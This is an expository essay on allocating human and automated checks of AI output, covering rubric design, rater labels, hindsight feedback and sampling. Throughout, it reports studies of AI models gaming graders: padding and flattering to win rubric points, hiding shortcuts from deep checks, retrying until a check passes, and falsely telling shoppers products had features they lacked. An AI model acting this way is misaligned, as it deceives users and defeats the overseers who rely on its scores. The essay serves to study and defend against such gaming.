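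The same behaviour can have different causes in different people. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. One knew it was happening and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Another said it could happen unnoticed on a busy day. A third started paying attention again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

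The evidence that rewards shape what people check is strongest in auditing, where it comes from the experiment on inspection risk. Rewards may also explain why trial sponsors paid monitors to verify every entry, since many companies believed that the FDA preferred it. They explain less about peer review, where most reviewers are unpaid and miss simple omissions as well as difficult errors. Paying for correct answers does not always help. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study were paid for correct answers and still grew more confident in an AI's mistakes.

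Some checkers cannot see the evidence they need to check the claim that matters. A debate judge cannot read the hidden story, and a peer reviewer without patients' data has little chance of finding that a trial's authors invented some of it. The journal *Anaesthesia* tried to remove that obstacle. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that, for nine months from June 2023, the journal asked authors to supply anonymised patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial it sent for peer review.

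All three causes could be present in the same audit. The auditors whom Griffith and colleagues interviewed may have lacked a specialist's knowledge, responded to the way inspectors work, or sincerely mistaken verification for evaluation. Telling these causes apart would require experiments that change the auditor's instructions, rewards and access to expertise one at a time. Preference labels pose a similar problem, because a rater who picks the answer with more citations may have overlooked accuracy, rushed, or lacked the knowledge to judge it.

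### When the easy check is enough

Stopping after the easy check is the right choice when a deeper one would cost more than the errors it would prevent. Let *q* be the chance that work which has passed the easy check is wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a deeper check would find, *L* the loss from relying on wrong work, and *c* the cost of the deeper check. The deeper check is worth doing if

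*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a deeper review of a patch costs $100 and finds half of the remaining errors. In the earlier patch example, a patch that passes the strong check has a 2.4% chance of being wrong, so the review is worthwhile only if a wrong patch would cost more than about $8,200. A patch that passes the weak check has a 16.7% chance of being wrong, which lowers the threshold to $1,200. Even a weak check can be a sensible first step if it is cheap, because work that fails it needs no further review until somebody fixes it.

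This calculation changes once the producer works to pass the check. Suppose a coding agent can submit up to ten patches for each of 100 problems and stops when one passes the strong check. On 80 problems, its first patch is correct and passes. On the other 20, every patch is wrong, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing. About 13 of those 20 problems will end with a wrong patch that passes. The chance that a passing patch is wrong rises from 2.4% to 14%, and the deeper review becomes worthwhile once an error would cost more than about $1,400.

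The check is as strict as before, but the agent has had more chances to get past it. An agent that learns from each failure could pass sooner, though one that keeps repeating the same mistake might never pass. RLHF applies similar pressure across a whole training run.

A producer's motives can matter even without repeated attempts, as when a doctor invents a patient and makes the trial form match the record. Lean's kernel is much harder to exploit than a check that the two documents match, so an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs is more likely to succeed by finding a misstated problem than by getting the kernel to accept a faulty proof.

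## How to direct checking effort to what matters

A deeper check is worth doing when the loss it prevents outweighs the time and effort it takes. Most checkers must also decide how to divide a fixed amount of time among several claims. Rough estimates and a little arithmetic can help.

Suppose a school district is deciding whether to extend a tutoring scheme to all its schools. An AI model has written a report comparing pupils who joined the scheme with pupils who didn't, and a member of staff has 30 minutes to check it. The checker could work through five steps:

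1. State the decision. The district will either pay for the scheme in every school or leave it as it is.
2. List the claims that the decision rests on. The most important is a causal assumption, that the pupils who joined would otherwise have made the same progress as the rest. If keener pupils signed up, the report may credit the scheme with their keenness. The district also relies on the report's arithmetic and, to a small extent, on its citations.
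3. Estimate how likely each claim is to be wrong and what the error would cost.
4. Name a result that would show each claim to be false. For the assumption, it could be that the pupils who joined were already improving faster before the scheme began. A checker who can't name such a result doesn't yet have a diagnostic check.
5. Divide the time, giving each minute to the claim where it prevents the largest expected loss.

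### Dividing half an hour

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *L* the loss if the district relies on it anyway, and *k* the speed at which checking exposes an error. If the claim is wrong, the chance that the checker has found out after *t* minutes is 1 − *e*⁻ᵏᵗ. Checking the claim for *t* minutes therefore averts an expected loss of

*pL*(1 − *e*⁻ᵏᵗ).

The next minute spent checking a claim averts roughly *pLk* × *e*⁻ᵏᵗ, which shrinks as the checker spends longer on that claim. The best plan is to spend each minute on the claim for which this amount is currently largest. The table uses invented estimates for the tutoring report.

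| Claim | Chance of error (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | Speed (*k*) | Starting value per minute (*pLk*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The citations are in the right format | 0.2 | $1,000 | 1 | $200 |
| The arithmetic is right | 0.05 | $20,000 | 0.5 | $500 |
| The causal assumption holds | 0.2 | $100,000 | 0.05 | $1,000 |

The assumption deserves nearly all of the checking time, even though it is slow to check. If it is wrong, the checker needs about 14 minutes for an even chance of finding the error, compared with 42 seconds for a badly formatted citation.

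| Minutes on citations, arithmetic and assumption | Expected loss averted | Expected errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.5 and 28.5 | $15,700 | 0.18 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | $9,100 | 0.33 |
| 14, 14 and 2 | $3,100 | 0.27 |

The best split averts five times as much loss as the last one but finds fewer errors. It gives citations no time because the first minute spent on them is worth $200, while even the last minute spent on the assumption is worth $240. A manager who counted findings would rank the three plans in almost the reverse order. A better measure, proposed by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, is how far human oversight reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

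### When more time will not help

The plan depends on the checker having some way to test the assumption. If *k* for the assumption is below 0.01, the first minute spent testing it averts less expected loss than a minute spent on citations. At 0.005, the checker should still spend about 26 minutes on the assumption after the quick checks, but the whole half hour averts only $3,300 of the $21,200 expected loss.

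The district then has three better options than checking for longer. It can get better tools for checking, such as the pupils' test scores from before the scheme or a statistician's help. It can reduce the stake by trying the scheme in a few more schools first. If that cut the possible loss from $100,000 to $10,000, the expected loss from a bad assumption would fall from $20,000 to $2,000 without any checking. Or it can refuse to rely on the report. Signing off the report after a futile half hour would be worse, because badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, as Gaube and colleagues warn.

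Research by AI agents shows that checking the important decisions is valuable but difficult. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social-science studies on four datasets, including population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In one version, people had to approve the research question, the strategy for identifying cause and effect, and the decision to publish. In the other, each stage led automatically to the next. Experts found critical failures in 16% of the 100 runs with human approval and 72% of the 100 without it.

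The approvals account for only part of the improvement. In the version with approvals, fixed programs also prepared the data and ran the statistics, while the other version relied on code that the AI wrote. A further 80 runs suggested that both the approvals and the fixed programs helped. The causal strategy was still not credible in 35% of runs with human review, compared with 69% without it. Often the data could not support the comparison that the AI proposed, and a reviewer can't fix that by spending longer on the review.

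Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for dividing a person's effort between approving individual stages and overseeing the whole project. A stage's share rises with the number of candidate answers the AI generates there. It falls to zero if effort at that stage achieves too little compared with general oversight.

### Sampling by stake and at random

An organisation that receives thousands of pieces of work can examine only some of them closely. Auditors often choose by *monetary-unit sampling*, in which they select individual dollars and examine the invoice each one belongs to, so larger invoices are more likely to be selected.

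Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices worth $1 million in total. Ten are for $50,000 each, and the other 990 average about $505. If the auditor picks 50 invoices at random, each large one has only a 5% chance of being picked. With monetary-unit sampling, the auditor starts at a random dollar and selects the invoice containing every 20,000th dollar after that. This selects all ten large invoices and about 25 small ones, so the auditor covers more than half the money by examining about 35 invoices.

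A team overseeing coding agents could weight its checks by the estimated damage an error would cause. A change to payment code might get 500 times the weight of a change to a help page. Sponsors of clinical trials apply similar reasoning in risk-based monitoring.

Sampling by stake can miss important items if their recorded stakes are wrong. If somebody enters a $50,000 debt as $200, the auditor has a 1% chance of selecting it. A dangerous code change would be similarly unlikely to be checked if a coding agent described it as routine. The team should therefore also check some work at random, regardless of its rating, and select it only after the producer has finished.

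Random deep checks can also discourage shortcuts. Suppose an AI model in training earns 1 point for a shortcut that fools the ordinary grader and an average of 0.6 points for an honest attempt. The developer examines a random share *s* of the answers closely and changes the score of any shortcut found to −3. If the deep check catches every shortcut it examines, a shortcut earns 1 − 4*s* on average, so honest work earns more once *s* exceeds 10%. If it catches only half of them, the developer has to examine more than 20% of the answers.

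A model might instead learn to hide its shortcuts from the deep check. Something similar happened in Google's Gemini training run, where the model mentioned its shortcuts less often once a penalty could affect its written reasoning. Developers can guard against this by keeping some deep checks out of training and using them only to measure the model's behavior.

### What raters should record

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* raises the possibility that, if more capable models learn more from each example, developers should buy far fewer preference labels and spend much more on each. The extra money could pay for the time checkers need to open the sources an answer cites.

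Raters could also record which answer is more accurate and, separately, which is easier to read. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects that made a similar separation, collecting people's preferences between answers separately from their judgements of whether an answer broke set rules.

Separate labels let the developer decide how much each quality counts. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 answers, selection lowered correctness when its correlation with polish was −0.5. Swapping the weights of the two qualities would instead raise correctness by 1.71 standard deviations. This gain depends on accurate correctness labels, but Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall impressions influence their answers to specific questions. Having different people judge accuracy and presentation might limit this influence.

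Separate scores can also reveal damage that a combined score hides. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions using *rubrics*, lists of criteria that another AI model checks one by one. Three stronger AI models then compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

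Raters also need a way to record that they could not verify an answer. If they must choose between two answers they can't check, they will probably choose the better-presented one, and the developer won't be able to distinguish that label from any other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that offering "I don't know" as a survey answer can change the results dramatically, which suggests that many people otherwise give opinions they don't hold. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests.

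These findings don't show how well a "could not verify" option would work in preference labelling. Raters might use it to avoid effort, so a developer would need to include some answers that a careful rater can verify and track how often each rater marks them "could not verify". The developer could leave the remaining unverified pairs out of the accuracy data or send them to an expert.

### Rubrics in which one failure caps the score

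Rubrics usually add up points, so an answer can miss the one thing that matters and make up the score with easy extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on such a rubric. When told "My baby has a fever," it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

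Before any training, the researchers tested the rubrics by editing answers to 300 medical questions. Deleting the key advice lowered the average score by only 0.9 points, but naming one more relevant item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3.

They then trained a small model with several ways of combining the criteria. In the table, coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria not used in training. An AI judge assigned both scores.

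| How the criteria combine | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with changed weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, where one failure loses the group's points | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with extra failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Changing the weights did not improve appropriateness, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the benefit may come from judging related criteria together rather than from stricter scoring. All the trained models still scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness, though the untrained model's cautious answers met few of the detailed criteria.

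Other researchers cap the whole score. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide criteria into essential and additional ones, and set the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Their models outperformed models trained on final answers alone, but the method also changed several other things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap. In *CARE* (2026), breaking a single rule against gaming also cancels the reward.

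A strict cap makes training less effective, because a model learns from differences in reward between better and worse answers. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all of a question's criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of the batches of answers received identical rewards, and the model could learn nothing from them. A developer should probably reserve the cap for a few criteria, such as telling the parent of a seriously ill baby to seek care.

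### How models game rubrics

A rubric can fail because the grader applies it badly. Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger models to check whether answers met the criteria that the grader had newly credited as training went on. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

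The wrongly credited answers fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer included only some of the things the criterion required. In the second, the grader credited something that wasn't in the answer. In the third, the answer only mentioned the right topic or a related idea. Both graders made these mistakes in about the same proportions, but the weak grader made roughly seven times as many.

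In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether graders could distinguish answers that met a criterion from answers that only made general statements. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and deleted everything that met the criterion, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a heart patient lived. The model only said that guidelines vary by region, and the grader gave it credit.

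Their remedy is to score each criterion on whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it, then count only the lowest of the three scores. They also give more weight to criteria that the model often fails, but never so much that a "nice-to-have" outweighs a "must-have". The full method, which includes other changes, raised accuracy on a set of medical questions by 6 to 20 percentage points compared with training with an ordinary grader.

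Better grading can't fix what the rubric leaves out. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Listing ten facts that a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. Training a model on these rubrics therefore rewards it for writing more.

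Developers can also make the rubric less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes removing some criteria at random at each training step, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. This may discourage tricks aimed at particular criteria, but it can't add criteria the rubric lacks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models also exploit graders through flattery, self-praise and length. The researchers planted biases in graders to study how such tricks develop during training. Blocking one trick may increase another, an effect called reward bias substitution.

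### Which labels experts should redo

Experts can't label everything, and they may not need to. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had an AI model label every pair of answers and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. Labels near the bottom were the most likely to be wrong, so people corrected a selection of those, and the researchers repeated the process with the improved data. The method matched full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort.

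Matching human labels is a lower standard than being right, because the labelers may favor fluency or length. Xu and colleagues also chose pairs by the likelihood of error (*p* in the tutoring example) and ignored the stakes (*L*). A developer could multiply the two, so that an expert reviews a slightly doubtful answer about a drug dose before a very doubtful one about a film.

Ranking by doubt can also miss errors that raters share. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, the reward model will score it higher too, and the pair will never look doubtful. The same problem could affect the system in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which passes uncertain cases to a more expensive AI judge. Sending experts a random sample of the high-stakes pairs, including those on which everyone agrees, would help reveal these errors.

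### Ratings after the consequences

Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a misleading answer can get a high rating by raising their hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when feedback comes after the consequences. Their chatbot advised shoppers on products whose features only the chatbot could see. For example, a shopper might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer had it.

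The evaluator gave ordinary feedback right after the conversation, but gave hindsight feedback only after an AI model had simulated what happened next, such as the shopper discovering that the new television was not 8K. AI models also played the shoppers and evaluators during training. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the televisions were 8K, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none were.

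Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes, as long as the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. They would depend on it if the simulation assumed the chatbot's claims were true.

Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people. They scored each decision as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the person's requirement. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product.

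| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they learned what they had bought. The experiment used a small model, simple choices and answers generated in advance. In shopping, one fact can show whether the advice was good, but the effects of medical or business advice may take years to appear and may have many causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases would need more elaborate simulations.

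In some tasks the consequences are easy to produce. Before the rater scores a billing program, a developer could run it on a refund, or, for an answer about cooked rice, show the rater what the cited pages say. This form of rater assistance works only if the designer picks a consequence that would reveal the error.

### Testing whether the checking works

A team can test its checking procedure by planting silent defects and weighting each one by the loss it would cause. Suppose it plants 10 formatting errors, 6 arithmetic errors and 4 false assumptions that would cause the same losses as in the tutoring example.

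| Procedure | Formatting errors found | Arithmetic errors found | False assumptions found | Share of errors found | Share of loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 25% |
| B | 2 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 40% | 68% |

Procedure B is better, but four serious errors are too few to measure it well. A procedure that finds half of all false assumptions has a 31% chance of finding at least three out of four. If Procedure B found 30 out of 40, its true rate would probably lie between 60% and 86%. The team should also include sound work in the test, since a checker who rejected everything would find every planted error.

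The same kind of test works for AI graders. Yu and colleagues added 1,000 bad responses to an ordinary test of their grader, including some with no final answer and some written to fool it. On ordinary responses, the grader was 94.6% accurate when it could see the correct answer and the image, and 95.0% accurate when both were hidden. But hiding them cut undeserved credit from 22.4% to 18.0% on responses written to fool it, and from 15.7% to 11.5% on those with no final answer. The ordinary test alone would have missed most of this difference.

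The team also needs to compare its results with those of accepting all the AI's work unchecked. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies scored below that baseline. In the tutoring example, accepting the report unchecked leaves an expected loss of $21,200, and the best half hour of checking reduces it to $5,500. The net benefit is that $15,700 reduction minus the checker's pay and any losses from rejecting good reports.

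Finally, somebody should review how the checkers reached their conclusions. A checker who compared the pupils' earlier scores and found no problem has done valuable work but has no error to report. If managers reward only the errors found, this checker will look worse than one who corrected six citations. Reviewers can ask which result would have shown the claim to be false, where the checker looked for it and what they found. They should also ask for the scores or test output, because Wu found that people readily write plausible reasons for choices they never made. This makes the deeper work easier to review and gives checkers less reason to avoid it.

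### Errors in the risk estimates, and other costs

Checkers can often choose where to spend their time without knowing these numbers accurately. The next table shows what happens when the checker of the tutoring report has false beliefs about the causal assumption, whose true chance of being wrong stays at 20%.

| The checker's mistake | Minutes on the assumption | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | $15,700 |
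| Estimates a 2% chance of error | 22.7 | $14,700 |
| Estimates a 0.2% chance of error | 16.7 | $12,500 |
| Leaves the assumption off the list | 0 | $1,200 |

Underestimating the risk a hundredfold does much less harm than forgetting to list the claim, because the other two checks are quick and leave plenty of time for the assumption. Bad estimates would do more harm if several claims were slow to check.

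An error in *k* can create false confidence. If *k* for the assumption is really 0.005 but the checker believes it is 0.05, the planned split is still close to the best one, but it leaves an expected loss of $18,000 instead of the $5,500 the checker predicts. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* calls for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources people put into it, which would help teams estimate *k*. Teams can also estimate *k* with planted errors.

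If the checker spends five of the 30 minutes planning, by writing the list and making the estimates, the remaining 25 minutes of checking avert $14,400 in losses. That is still far more than the $3,100 averted by spending nearly all the time on citations and arithmetic. Five minutes of planning might not be worthwhile for a routine task with little at stake, so a team could write one list for each type of work and reuse it, though people may start to fill it in without thinking.

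Reminding checkers to focus on the important claims is easier than any of this, but the practice alert that Joe and colleagues tested did not shift auditors' effort towards subjective inputs. Asking what would make a claim false may work better, since negative wording led audit managers to plan more hours for the steps that required judgement.

The model treats claims as independent, but they often aren't. An error in an easy item, such as an invented reference in a scientific paper, can be a reason to doubt the rest, so a quick look at the easy items can be worthwhile. A checker who finds such an error should raise the estimates of *p* for the other claims and then check the assumption.

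Estimates of *L* also depend on whose losses count. A company might value the loss from a faulty medical answer at the cost of a complaint, while the patient could lose far more. Very rare disasters are hard to include because nobody can test whether their probability is one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a million, a $100 billion loss has an expected cost of $100,000, enough to dominate the tutoring checker's plan. For such risks, an organisation may do better to set a minimum level of checking in advance or limit what the AI system can do.
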